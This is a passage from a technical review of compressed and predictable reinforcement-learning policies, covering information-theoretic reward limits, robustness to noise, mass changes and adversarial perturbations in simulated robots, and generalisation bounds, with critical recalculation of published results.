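where $n$ is the number of steps. The gap matters little if $F$ is large, but for $F=0.3$ the bounds allow anything from 0.3 to about 4.2 bits. A policy with a rate of 0.3 bits in RPC's sense might therefore need several bits per step if its observations had to travel over a real link.

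### The most a sensor allows

The data-rate theorem concerns whether a system stays within bounds. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, calculate how much reward a given sensor allows, whatever the policy and however long the training. For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, they need two numbers. One is $q$, the best expected reward of a policy that ignores the sensor. The other is the mutual information $I(O;S)$ between the sensor's reading and the state. No policy can then earn more than the largest $p$ for which

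$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le I(O;S).$$

Suppose a car has drifted left or right with equal probability and has one chance to steer back. A blind policy succeeds half the time, so $q=0.5$. A sensor that indicates the correct side nine times in ten provides 0.53 bits of information, and the formula gives a limit of 0.9 on the success rate. The car reaches this limit by steering according to the sensor. The formula also applies when a bottleneck inside the policy restricts the information. If only 0.3 bits get through, the car can succeed at most 81 per cent of the time.

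Majumdar and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated robot that has to get past six randomly placed cylinders. The robot measures distances along several rays and then picks one of ten fixed paths, and its expected reward is the probability of avoiding a collision. They estimated from samples, with 95 per cent confidence, that no policy using five rays can exceed 0.79. A neural network that used fifty rays reached about 0.86. More training cannot bring a five-ray policy up to that level, so a designer who needs 0.86 has to replace the sensor.

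For tasks with several steps, the method works backwards from the last step and must consider every possible sequence of actions. Ten actions over five steps give 100,000 sequences. The method also requires a finite list of actions and an accurate mathematical model of the sensor, so it cannot yet calculate a limit for a humanoid with 21 continuous joint commands.

### Lower returns in practice

Eysenbach and colleagues call RPC's lower reward on the training task a "likely irreconcilable" limitation of using few bits. Any policy that fits a budget of 0.3 bits also fits a budget of 3, so a tighter budget can never raise the best possible return. That return stays the same only if the task doesn't need the extra bits. The researchers are more hopeful about fixing RPC's weaker exploration.

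RPC's lowest scores come from *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*. On the walking humanoid, SAC scored 317 and You, Wang and Liu's own version of RPC scored 53. When they ran the original RPC program, it scored 2 on the humanoid but 951 on the two-legged walker, close to SAC's score. They attribute RPC's poor performance to how little information about the state its policies use.

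Their results don't establish this. They do not report the bit budget, and LZ-SAC, which does not restrict what the policy observes, did even worse on the same humanoid. The average of 53 also has a margin of error of 48 over 20 runs. If they calculated the margin in the usual way, at least one run must have scored above 300, while most scored far less. If every run had the same budget, that budget was enough for walking, and most runs failed to learn to walk.

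The penalty on information may have risen too early in those humanoid runs. Its weight can climb from its starting value of one millionth to 1 in about 46,000 updates with the step size that Eysenbach and colleagues published. The humanoid trained for a million steps, so the penalty could have become large before the policy learned to walk. Lu and colleagues saw a strong early penalty prevent learning. Repeating the humanoid runs with a slower rise in the penalty would test this explanation.

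### Choosing a bit rate

A designer can choose a bit rate by plotting performance against bits. Kostina and Hassibi give a formula for this curve that is exact for a single number with normally distributed noise. For the deviation that quadruples, with a noise variance of 1, the lowest possible mean squared deviation at a rate of $R$ bits is

$$b=1+\frac{1}{2^{2(R-2)}-1}.$$

| Bits per step | Mean squared deviation |
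|---|---|
| 2 | Grows without limit |
| 2.1 | 7.7 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.07 |
| Unlimited | 1 |

Going from 2.1 to 3 bits removes 95 per cent of the avoidable deviation, and further bits help little. Kostina and Hassibi plot a curve of the same shape for their example, where performance collapses below about 1.4 bits per step and hardly improves above 4.3.

There is no such formula for a learned policy, so the designer has to measure the curve by training policies at several budgets, for example 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 bits per observation, with several runs at each. The return is then plotted against the bits the policies actually use. It helps to look at the individual runs as well as the averages, because a few runs that fail to learn can look like a shortage of information.

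The shape of the curve offers another check. Atay and colleagues point out that finding the lowest directed information for a given cost is a convex problem, so on the best possible curve each extra bit lowers the cost by no more than the one before. If the measured cost stays flat at first and then drops sharply, some of the policies on the flat part probably do worse than they could with the same information.

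RPC's penalty per bit also helps in choosing how many bits to allow. Once training has settled, the penalty approximates the reward that one more bit would bring, which is the slope of the curve. If it settles at 0.02 points on a task with 1,000 steps, an extra bit per observation would add about 20 points to a run.

The best amount of information is usually a little above the steep part of the curve. If the deviation in the example grows by a factor of 4.2 instead of 4, the lowest possible mean squared deviation rises from 7.7 to 25 at 2.1 bits, but only from 1.33 to 1.38 at 3 bits. A policy with barely enough information for its training conditions can therefore fail badly when the task becomes slightly harder.

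## Whether predictable policies are more robust

The RPC, LZ-SAC and TERL papers all present robustness as a main benefit of simple or regular behaviour. A policy is robust if its return stays high when something changes after training, and the effect of predictability depends on what changes.

| Disturbance | Example for the car | How a simple policy could cope | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
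| Missing observations | The camera drops out for a second | It continues from its own forecast | The forecast drifts away from the truth |
| Sensor noise | Rain blurs the image | It doesn't use most of the blurred detail | The noise reaches the detail it does use |
| Action noise | The steering motor is imprecise | It keeps to situations where small errors matter little | It reacts too little to correct the errors |
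| Changed mass or friction | A heavy load, or ice | It keeps a wide margin | Commands that used to work no longer do |
| An adversary | Someone paints false lane markings | The attacker has fewer inputs to exploit | The attacker aims at exactly those inputs |

Missing observations are most dangerous in unstable tasks such as balancing a broomstick, where errors grow until the next observation arrives.

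### The argument from few bits

Eysenbach and colleagues argue that if a policy ignores 99.9 per cent of the bits it observes, corrupting a random bit is unlikely to change its behaviour. The argument has three steps:

1. The policy's actions depend on only a few bits of each observation.
2. A disturbance mostly affects the other bits.
3. The actions therefore change little, and so does the return.

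A low bit rate is weak evidence for the first step, since RPC doesn't count the bits that its model predicted. The rate also doesn't show which sensors the policy relies on. Suppose a car has ten sensors that measure its distance from the lane marking, and they always agree in the simulator. A policy that reads one sensor uses the same number of bits as a policy that averages all ten, so a penalty on information is the same for both. On the road, each sensor has an independent error of about 10 centimetres. Averaging all ten reduces the error to about 3 centimetres. The policy that reads one sensor still has an error of about 10 centimetres, and it loses its only measurement of the distance if that sensor breaks.

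The second step fails when a disturbance affects the information that the policy kept. Pacelli and Majumdar tested this with a simulated robot arm, guided by a depth camera, that has to lift a mug. In training, they turned the mug by up to 45 degrees either way and placed it within 5 centimetres of a central point in each direction. They then turned it to any angle, or widened the range of positions by half. The table gives the share of 1,000 attempts that failed.

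| Test | Ordinary policy | Policy with a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Any angle | 18.2% | 13.2% |
| Wider range of positions | 36.7% | 35.8% |

A mug is nearly symmetrical, so its angle matters only when the handle gets in the way, and the bottleneck helped when the angle was unfamiliar. The arm always needs the mug's position, and both policies did equally badly when the position was outside the familiar range.

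A bottleneck's design also affects what it discards. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compares two designs on a standard set of robot-arm tasks. Keeping a fixed number of image features, selected with guidance from the written instruction, raised the success rate from 83.2 to 97.0 per cent. A variational penalty on information lowered the success rate. The tests did not add disturbances, but the results suggest that a uniform penalty per bit can remove details that the task needs.

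The third step holds only if an unchanged action is still a good one. Extra mass or a slippery floor changes what the commands do without corrupting the observations, so a robust policy may have to act differently. The car that keeps its wheel fixed in gusty wind uses no information, but it drifts across the road. Small changes in action can also have large effects at certain moments. When Eysenbach and colleagues attacked a simulated walking robot, it was most vulnerable just before its feet left the ground, because the last push determines its path through the air.

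Robustness to changed dynamics therefore needs a separate argument. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that behaviour that worked under all the variations in training is likely to work under new ones, provided it doesn't react to irrelevant details. A compressed policy may also leave a larger safety margin, such as a longer distance to the car in front. Both ideas are plausible, but neither follows from a low bit rate.

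### A guarantee for acting blind

Eysenbach and colleagues proved a guarantee for the extreme case in which all observations are missing. The open-loop policy takes each representation from the model's forecast, and the reactive policy takes it from the encoder as usual. If $R$ is the discounted return of a run and $C$ limits the discounted sum of the information costs, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}[R]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{reactive}}[R]-R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2},$$

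where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. The two policies differ only in where their representations come from, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their trajectories equals the total information cost. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with a divergence of $C$ give any event probabilities that differ by at most $\sqrt{C/2}$. Here $C$ is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

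The formula assumes that returns can't be negative. The printed proof also sums the costs without discounting them, although $C$ limits the discounted sum. Essentially the same bound holds for the discounted sum if $R_{\max}$ is the return from earning the highest possible reward at every step.

When returns are non-negative, no policy can lose more than $R_{\max}$, so the bound guarantees nothing once $C$ reaches 2 nats. At a discount factor of 0.99, a run has about 100 effective steps, so that threshold is 0.02 nats (0.029 bits) per step. Eysenbach and colleagues state this limit, but their policies use far more bits per step. The walker uses 0.3 bits (0.21 nats) per step, so $C$ is about 21 and the bound allows a loss of 3.2 times $R_{\max}$. At 0.1 bits per step, it still allows a loss of 1.9 times $R_{\max}$. The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithms, and if its "bits" are really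 nats, the walker's $C$ is 30 and the bound is even looser. Guaranteeing a loss of at most a tenth of $R_{\max}$ would limit a policy to one new bit every 3,500 steps.

They also proved a second bound. If a reactive policy earns the same positive reward at every step, this bound guarantees that the open-loop policy keeps at least a fraction $e^{-C/\gamma}$ of the return. That fraction is always above zero, but with $C$ at 21 nats it is less than a billionth. Only experiments can therefore show how well the published policies act without observations.

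### A guarantee from differential privacy

A different proof covers errors in a robot's estimate of its own state. Pacelli and Majumdar (2021), in *Robust Control Under Uncertainty via Bounded Rationality and Differential Privacy*, borrow the definition of differential privacy from statistics, under which replacing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any published result. They require that replacing the true state with an estimate hardly changes the probability of any control action.

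Their controller chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to

$$\rho(a)\,e^{-\beta H(s,a)},$$

where $H(s,a)$ is the expected cost of the action, including later costs, and $\rho$ is a default distribution that ignores the state. A small $\beta$ keeps the controller close to its default, and a large one makes it nearly always take the cheapest action. The main assumption is that $H$ changes by at most $l$ for each unit of error in the state. An error of size $d$ then changes the probability of any action by a factor of at most $e^{2\beta l d}$. From this they derive

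$$\text{extra cost}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\big(2\beta l d+D(\pi\,\|\,\rho)\big)\Big],$$

where $D(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$ measures how far the controller departs from its default.

Suppose a car is $x=0.5$ metres to the right of the lane's centre. Steering left costs $(1-x)/2$ and steering right costs $(1+x)/2$, so $l$ is 0.5 per metre. The default policy steers left or right with equal probability, and $\beta$ is 3. If the car's position estimate is exact, it steers left with probability 0.82, at an average cost of 0.34. If the estimate is 0.3 metres instead, the probability falls to 0.71 and the average cost rises to 0.39. The extra cost is 0.05, while the guarantee allows up to 0.76. Even steering right every time would cost only 0.75, so the guarantee rules nothing out here, and no other $\beta$ makes it useful. A controller that always took the lower-cost action would have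 steered left in both cases, with no extra cost.

The guarantee becomes useful for smaller errors. With an error of 2 centimetres and a $\beta$ of 50, it limits the extra cost to 0.11. But that controller steers left practically every time, so in this example the useful guarantee applies to a controller that uses its position estimate almost fully.

The result also covers only errors in the state estimate, not changes in mass, friction or the motors. For some systems, the costs of extreme actions change too fast, and the bound then holds only with a certain probability. Over several steps, the errors and the departures from the default add up inside the exponential, so the bound can grow very quickly with the length of a run. It never falls below $1/\beta$, even when the estimate is perfect and the extra cost is zero. Pacelli and Majumdar leave open how tight the bound is and how to compute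 it in practice.

The controller did better in simulation than these numbers would lead one to expect. It had to steady a small drone that started a metre to one side of its target and a metre below it. When the state estimates were exact, the standard controllers that assume this did best. When the estimates were noisy, a controller with a moderate $\beta$ did better than those. The best $\beta$ fell steadily as the noise grew in a simplified linear model, but not in the full model, averaged over 100 trials. In another simulation, a robot could reach its goal through a narrow gap or by a longer route through a wide one. As $\beta$ fell, the robot switched to the wide gap, where an error in position does less harm.

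### Sensor noise, gaps and attacks

Pacelli and Majumdar's earlier experiments show the drawback of a bottleneck under sensor noise. In one, a robot had five steps to stop at a point on a five-metre track between a wall and a pit of lava. In the other, a robot had to catch a ball using camera images.

| Test | Ordinary policy | Policy with a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Lava, training conditions | Cost 31.0 | Cost 36.2 |
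| Lava, typical sensor error of 1 metre | Cost 172.4 | Cost 37.4 |
| Ball, training conditions | Misses by 8.5 cm | Misses by 18.4 cm |
| Ball, moderate image noise (0.10) | Misses by 18.9 cm | Misses by 19.3 cm |
| Ball, strong image noise (0.25) | Misses by 187 cm | Misses by 27 cm |

In the lava task, the policy with the bottleneck drove into the wall from wherever it started, then moved a fixed distance to the goal. Hitting the wall put the robot at a known position, so it hardly needed its sensor. This works only if there is a wall the robot can hit without damage. In the ball task, the bottleneck made the robot less accurate at noise levels below 0.10, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

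Eysenbach and colleagues randomly dropped each observation with a set probability, up to the point where the policy received none. RPC filled the gaps with its model's predictions. They compared it with ordinary policies that used separately trained models to fill the gaps, and with the recurrent bottleneck. None of the methods had been trained with missing observations. On the running cheetah and the two-legged walker, all the methods did about equally well with complete observations, and RPC had the highest return when many were missing.

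RPC's advantage in this test probably comes from its forecasts, since it trains the policy to stay where the model is accurate. The test does not show that the tightest budget gives the most robust policy. The cheetah's policy used 0.1 bits per observation, but the walker's used 3, ten times the rate at which RPC had shown a large lead in compression.

Both attacks targeted a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant. In the first, an adversary shifted the robot's state slightly in the direction that most reduced the return estimated by the policy's critic. On average over 20 starting states per policy, the policy compressed to 0.3 bits withstood larger shifts than an uncompressed one. In the second attack, the adversary falsified the robot's observation at every step but didn't change its true state. The robot ended up on its back under policies with 3 bits or more and stayed upright under those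 with fewer.

The second adversary took only three small steps along the gradient to find each false observation. The encoder's noise makes that gradient less reliable, so a more persistent attacker might find weaknesses that this one missed. Eysenbach and colleagues claim only that compression brings some robustness, and they say it is not necessarily the best way to get it.

They also made the Ant heavier or its surfaces more slippery, with five training runs per setting. Compressed policies kept more of their return than an uncompressed one, and choosing between 0.3 and 3 bits meant trading performance against robustness. The changes had to be much larger than in earlier research because ordinary policies were already robust to smaller ones, so compression added little robustness to modest changes in weight or grip.

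### Better scores before the disturbance

A policy can get a higher return than others under a disturbance because it loses less, or because its return was higher to begin with. Saanum and colleagues added random noise to the observations on seven simulated tasks, at seven strengths, with 50 runs per strength. LZ-SAC had the highest average return at every strength, but under the strongest noise it kept 28 per cent of its noise-free return, while SAC kept 30 per cent. LZ-SAC therefore stayed ahead of SAC there only because its noise-free return was at least 7 per cent higher.

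Saanum and colleagues attribute part of LZ-SAC's lead to robustness gained from regular actions, but their results show no gain in robustness for LZ-SAC over SAC. Regular actions may still help, because SPAC also rewards them and, like MIRACLE, kept a larger share of its performance than LZ-SAC did.

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* reports enough about TERL for a fuller calculation. It tests trained policies under disturbance on six simulated tasks, with 20 training runs per method and 30 test runs for each. Three of its tables give the share of the original score that each method kept, although the headings call these figures "drops". The original scores below are averages over the six tasks, with TERL's score on each task set to 1. Multiplying them by the shares gives the scores under disturbance.

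| Method | Starting score | Share kept, mass × 1.5 | Resulting score | Share kept, sensor noise 0.10 | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TERL | 1.00 | 80.3% | 0.80 | 78.8% | 0.79 |
| SAC | 0.80 | 73.2% | 0.58 | 77.7% | 0.62 |
| RPC | 0.62 | 78.7% | 0.49 | 79.9% | 0.50 |
| LZ-SAC | 0.54 | 78.6% | 0.42 | 73.1% | 0.39 |

With a heavier body, TERL scores 0.22 more than SAC. If SAC had kept the same share of its starting score as TERL, the gap would still be 0.16, so about three quarters of TERL's advantage comes from its higher starting score. That higher start accounts for nearly all of TERL's advantage over RPC and LZ-SAC. Under sensor noise, it accounts for over 90 per cent of TERL's lead over SAC, and RPC keeps a slightly larger share of its starting score than TERL does. Under strong action noise, TERL keeps 90.1 per cent, RPC 90.7, SAC 89.1 and LZ-SAC only 68.4.

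The best evidence for TERL's robustness is the seven-point difference from SAC at the higher mass and the six-point difference at half the mass. Most of the other differences from SAC and RPC are below three points, and the tables include no margins of error.

The shares may also understate TERL's robustness, because a policy that never learned a task can't lose much on it. LZ-SAC scored almost nothing on the two humanoids, so its 78.6 per cent reflects the other four tasks. TERL's 80.3 per cent includes the humanoids, which may be easier to topple. Separate shares for each task would show whether this matters.

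Comparing methods that score equally well before any disturbance avoids the problem, and a study by You and colleagues includes one such comparison. Their method, maximum total correlation (MTC), rewards trajectories in which each state and action is easy to predict from everything before it. The total correlation of a trajectory is the amount of information saved by encoding all its steps together instead of one by one. On eight simulated tasks with 20 training runs each, MTC had the highest average scores under sensor noise, action noise and small changes of mass. SAC again scored lower before any disturbance, at about 90 per cent of MTC's score.

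On a task that only required keeping a two-legged body standing, MTC, SAC and RPC scored nearly the same without disturbance (983, 985 and 980). MTC did better than SAC under sensor noise, action noise and large changes in mass. You et al. then raised the required regularity within MTC. The undisturbed score stayed the same, the recorded trajectories became more compressible, and the policies withstood all three kinds of disturbance better. This is the clearest evidence that regular behaviour itself adds robustness, but it comes from one task, and a preference for regularity suits standing still.

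### Robustness from random actions

Training that rewards randomness can also make a policy robust. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, analyse training with an entropy bonus, the kind SAC uses. Their first theorem concerns an adversary who knows the policy and changes the rewards within a limited budget. The lowest expected reward this adversary can cause equals, up to a constant, the ordinary expected reward plus the policy's entropy. Maximising reward plus entropy therefore maximises the worst-case expected reward.

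Their example has two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. Suppose the adversary may replace each reward $r$ by $\tilde r$ as long as the sum of $e^{r-\tilde r}$ over the two actions is at most 2. A policy that always takes the first action normally earns 2. The adversary can lower that to about 1.31 if it also raises the reward of the second action, which the policy never takes, to keep the sum within the limit. Training with an entropy bonus of weight 1 produces a policy that takes the first action 73 per cent of the time. This policy normally earns 1.73 on average, and the adversary can only lower that to 1.62, by setting both rewards to 1.62. It therefore earns 0.27 less than the first policy in normal conditions and 0.31 more in the worst case.

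The second theorem covers changes in how the world responds to actions, and it has more conditions. The rewards must be positive, and the training must use a more pessimistic reward,

$$\bar r=\frac{1}{T}\log r(s_t,a_t)+H(S_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. Training on $\bar r$ then maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return under the original reward $r$. The adversary's budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the run, so a more random policy has a guarantee against larger changes. Eysenbach and Levine note that the entropy of the next state is usually hard to compute, and that their set of permitted changes differs from the sets that are standard in robust control.

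Their experiments show how randomness helps. A simulated arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. A policy trained without an entropy bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while SAC's policy took many routes, some of which still worked. In another task, the arm had to put a peg into a hole, and a search program moved the hole to the worst position within a given distance. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the policy trained with the entropy bonus did, and at larger distances neither did.

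Adding random noise to a finished policy doesn't have the same effect as training it with an entropy bonus. In a navigation task, noise helped the ordinary policy get around a new obstacle but also pushed the agent into penalized areas. The policy trained with the bonus varied its path where there was room and acted almost without randomness near those areas. In a test that moved the puck partway through a run, only the policy with the largest bonus coped with large shifts.

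### Purpose-built training and physical robots

The papers on RPC, LZ-SAC, TERL and MTC compare these methods with ordinary training or with one another, not with training designed for robustness. Eysenbach and Levine compared the entropy bonus with two robust training methods from 2019, in which a second player disturbs the policy's actions throughout training. In tests with changed body masses, over five training runs, a large entropy bonus did at least as well as either method. Less is therefore known about how predictability compares with robust training than about how randomness does.

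More recent purpose-built methods work in other ways. *Latent Policy Barrier* (2025) describes a method for robot arms that learn from demonstrations, and tests it in simulation and on a real robot that arranges cups and fits a belt onto pulleys. As the simulated disturbances increased, the method lost less performance than the other imitation methods tested. It is designed to keep the robot close to the situations in the demonstrations, which is similar to how RPC favors states where its model is accurate. Comparing the two methods on the same robot would show whether rewarding predictability improves robustness beyond what staying close to the demonstrations achieves.

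The noise, mass and attack results for RPC, LZ-SAC, TERL and MTC all come from simulation. The hardware evidence for regular control comes from Raffin and colleagues' oscillators, which moved a real four-legged robot faster than SAC's policy did, and from Mysore and colleagues' drone flights. Both moves from simulator to hardware changed the sensors, motors and friction together, so the results don't show which of these changes regular commands help with.

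### Opponents who can watch

The disturbances discussed so far didn't depend on what anyone had learned by watching the policy. An opponent who watches the policy can exploit its predictability. The simplest example is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins a euro if the sides match, and the second wins it if they don't. If the first player shows heads with probability $p$ and the second knows this, the second can win an average of $|2p-1|$ euros per round. This average rises from zero at $p=0.5$ to 20 cents at $p=0.6$, although the entropy of the choice falls only from 1 bit to 0.97.

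An opponent can exploit varied choices if they follow a pattern. A player who alternates between heads and tails shows heads half the time, but an opponent who remembers the previous round wins every time.

Patrolling has the same structure. Suppose a guard can watch one of two storerooms each night. The first holds goods worth 3 and the second goods worth 1. A burglar has observed the guard for weeks and takes everything from an unguarded room.

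| Guard's rule | Burglar's best average haul |
|---|---|
| Alternate between the rooms | 2 |
| Toss a coin every night | 1.5 |
| Always watch the first room | 1 |
| Watch the first room with probability 3/4 | 0.75 |

The coin toss has the highest entropy, but it does worse than always guarding the valuable room, which is completely predictable. The best policy randomizes between the rooms with probabilities $\frac34$ and $\frac14$. Training with an entropy bonus can produce this policy, but only with a suitable reward. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of possible rewards, there is a single reward for which this kind of training leads to the policy with the best worst case. That reward is the logarithm of the best policy's own probabilities, here $\log\frac34$ and $\log\frac14$, so the designer has to find that policy before writing the reward.

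The TERL paper (You, Wang and Liu) names poker in its conclusion as a task where a preference for simple behaviour can do harm. A player who bets only with strong hands is easy to read, and the others fold whenever that player bets. If the final bet is as large as the pot, then by the standard calculation the player should bluff once for every two bets with a strong hand, because the opponent then gains nothing on average by calling or by folding. The player can do this without acting at random, by always bluffing with certain weak hands and never with others, because opponents can't see the cards and so can't tell which bets are bluffs.

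### Whether the two results conflict

The arguments for predictable policies and for random ones overlap, because in both cases the action depends only loosely on the observation. False observations can't affect how a policy acts if it always takes the same action or chooses at random. Since an entropy bonus also limits information, Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that some of its known benefits may come from compression. The guarantee from differential privacy also applies to both, since the default distribution $\rho$ can be uniformly random or concentrated on one habitual action.

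RPC, LZ-SAC, TERL and MTC all build on SAC, which already rewards random actions, and SAC is also the main baseline for the last three. Their results show what a preference for regularity adds to SAC, so they don't compare predictability with randomness either.

The theories have opposite implications for how a policy should treat uncertainty in its environment. PARL, the method of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of the next state's entropy from the reward. Eysenbach and Levine's pessimistic reward adds that entropy, because an adversary finds it harder to exploit a policy where the outcome is already uncertain.

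Variety helps when something blocks the usual route or when an opponent is watching, while regularity seems to help more with noisy sensors and a heavier body. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a related distinction between random actions, which protect against an adversary with local information, and visiting many different states, which protects against changes made with knowledge of the whole task. It also proves that adding a bonus for random actions to a bonus for varied states weakens the guarantee against changed dynamics. A policy can visit many states without being random, as a car on a long fixed circuit does, so visiting varied states is compatible with a low entropy rate.

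Random policies are often robust only on average. If six of ten routes avoid a new obstacle, a policy that picks one of the ten at random succeeds in 60 per cent of runs, and nobody can predict which ones. A policy with one fixed route succeeds every time or never, so the operator can tell from a single failed run that something is wrong.

A policy can be predictable to one observer and unpredictable to another. For example, the guard's employer can draw a year of random choices in advance and keep the list secret. The employer then knows where the guard will be on any night, while the burglar knows only the odds.

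## Whether simple policies carry over to new tasks

A policy generalises if it does well on tasks or environments that were not in its training set, such as a new maze or a peg of a new shape. Policies often fail to generalise because they overfit, meaning they learn details that hold only in training. Limiting a policy's information should reduce overfitting, because a policy that can't tell its training environments apart can't memorise a separate solution for each.

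Suppose a policy learns a game on 500 levels, each with its own background picture. It could memorize the right moves for each level and use the background to look them up, but this would fail on any new level. Identifying one of 500 equally likely levels takes $\log_2 500 = 8.97$ bits. A policy that receives only three bits about the level can sort the levels into roughly eight groups, so its moves have to suit about 60 levels, which makes them more likely to suit a new level than moves memorized for a single one.

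This argument holds only if the total information a policy takes in over a run is limited. At 0.3 bits per observation, the rate of Eysenbach and colleagues' walker, a policy takes in 300 bits over 1,000 steps, which is more than enough to identify a level. The training levels must also vary. A policy trained on a single maze can memorise a fixed sequence of 30 moves, which uses no information from observations but fails in almost every other maze. The network's weights store that sequence, which contains up to 60 bits if each move is one of four.

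### A bound and its assumptions

Eysenbach and colleagues state a bound on overfitting for RPC. They assume that a random environment $M$ is a mixture of deterministic environments, each described by a string of $b$ random bits. Let $R(M)$ be a policy's expected return in the random environment and $R(\hat M)$ its return in one deterministic environment drawn from the mixture. If the policy uses at most $C$ bits, the bound is

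$$P\big(|R(\hat M)-R(M)|>\epsilon\big)\le\frac{C+1}{2b\epsilon^2-1}.$$

If a policy uses few bits, its return in one observed environment is unlikely to differ much from its average return.

The bound can't hold as printed. A policy that observes nothing has $C=0$. In a world with $b=1{,}000$ where the return equals the first random bit, its average return is 0.5, and its return in every deterministic environment is either 0 or 1. The gap is therefore always 0.5, but the formula gives a gap above 0.4 a probability of at most 0.3 per cent.

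The proof only cites a 2018 theorem by Bassily and colleagues, which uses the symbols differently. In that theorem, $b$ is the number of independent training examples, the score is an average over them, and $C$ is the information that the finished policy holds about them. With these meanings, the bound makes sense. For 500 training levels, returns between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon=0.2$, a policy that holds 10 bits about its training levels has at most a 28 per cent chance of such a gap. At 38 bits or more, the bound gives no guarantee. RPC, however, limits the information that a policy takes in while it runs, and the memorised maze shows that this can be zero even when the weights hold a great deal of information about the training levels.

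### Early results

The first experiments with bottlenecks, in 2019 and 2020, were encouraging. Igl and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and collects a coin at the end of a run through a level. They trained policies on 500 levels and tested them on new levels of the highest difficulty. All the policies already had two standard protections against overfitting, a penalty on large weights and random changes to the images. Adding dropout or batch normalisation, two common methods that introduce noise, lowered the test score. Adding the bottleneck with selective noise raised the score, which was higher than with any other method on average over three training runs.

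In the second task, an agent had to cross up to three rooms to reach a goal, in a layout that changed in every run. Policies trained with the bottleneck and selective noise solved 43 per cent of layouts with two rooms and 21 per cent of those with three. Fully trained policies without a bottleneck solved under 3 per cent of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones.

Igl and colleagues also tested the idea on labelled data, where each example contained two signals of its class, only one of which stayed the same in the test data. The bottleneck relied more on that signal than the other methods did, especially with few examples. The other signal could take many forms for the same class, which made it more complicated. The test therefore shows that a bottleneck can find the general rule when that rule is also simpler.

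Lu and colleagues reported the most striking transfer, in a CartPole task where a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They trained a policy with a bottleneck on push forces from 7 to 13 and pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55, then tested it with forces of 80 and 160 and lengths of 1.7, 3.4 and 6.8. It scored above 195 out of 200 in all six combinations. In a separate test over less extreme values, an ordinary policy failed at unfamiliar pole lengths, while the one with a bottleneck handled almost all of them.

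The six extreme combinations differ less from the training conditions than they appear to. In the standard CartPole simulator, how fast a push tilts the pole depends on the force divided by the pole's length. That ratio ranged from 13 to 29 in training and from 12 to 94 in the extreme tests, with two of the six combinations inside the training range. A longer pole also falls more slowly. The policy still had to control a cart that moved much faster than in training.

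Lu and colleagues chose the strength of the bottleneck by evaluating policies as they increased the penalty, apparently on the test settings. This would make the results look better than a designer could expect in practice. The choice matters because the number of successful settings first rose with the penalty and then fell sharply. On a simulated humanoid with altered mass and joint damping, the best penalty raised the average reward in unfamiliar settings by about 30 per cent.

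In another test of transfer, Eysenbach and colleagues trained RPC to push an object to different places with a simulated arm. For each new task, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, a search program then chose one or two of the learned representations, and RPC's model and policy turned each into a long series of actions. This was faster than training SAC from scratch, although SAC eventually overtook it on a task with a wall in the way. They did not try representations from an uncompressed policy trained on the same pushing task, so the gain could come from the earlier training rather than the compression.

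### Blindfolding the demonstrator

More recently, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, trained policies by behaviour cloning from human demonstrators who saw only part of the scene, while the learner was given the full images. A demonstrator who can see a whole maze takes the shortest path, which is different in every maze. One who sees only the nearest squares has to search, and the same way of searching can work in many mazes.

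Their theorem concerns the average loss across tasks, which is the return of the best policy for each task minus that of the cloned policy. Up to constants, the loss is at most

$$RH\left(e_{\text{expert}}+e_{\text{fit}}+\sqrt{\frac{I\,|A|\log(|A|/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{\log(|\Pi|m/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

$R$ is the highest possible return and $H$ is the number of steps in a run. The first error measures how far the demonstrator is from optimal, and the second measures how imperfectly the learner copies the training data. In the third term, $I$ is the mutual information between the task and what the demonstrator bases its actions on, $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, and $m$ is the number of demonstrated tasks. The last term shrinks with $n$, the number of demonstrations per task, and grows with $|\Pi|$, the number of policies the learner could choose from. The bound holds with probability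 at least $1-2\delta$.

With everything else fixed, the error across tasks scales with $\sqrt{I/m}$, so halving $I$ lowers the error as much as doubling the number of tasks, $m$. If a demonstrator uses 4 bits about each maze and demonstrates 200 mazes, $\sqrt{I/m}$ is $\sqrt{4/200}=0.14$. A mask that cuts the 4 bits to 2 lowers this to 0.10, which would take 400 mazes without the mask. At 20 demonstrations per maze, the mask saves 4,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. It saves less than half of the demonstrators' time, because masked demonstrations in the maze experiment took 51.6 steps on average instead of 28.6. The 4,000 masked demonstrations would take about 206,000 steps, compared with 229,000 for the 8,000 ordinary ones.

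The bound explains the direction of the effect but not its size. With four actions, runs of 500 steps, 95 per cent confidence, $I=1$ and the unstated constants set to 1, the third term alone stays above the largest possible loss until there are about five million training mazes. Zisselman and colleagues never measure $I$. The proof takes the third term from a theorem about networks that pass their own input through a limited representation. Here the limit applies to the demonstrator, and the learner could still memorise details of the full images, so it isn't clear that the theorem applies.

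### Mazes, keys and pegs

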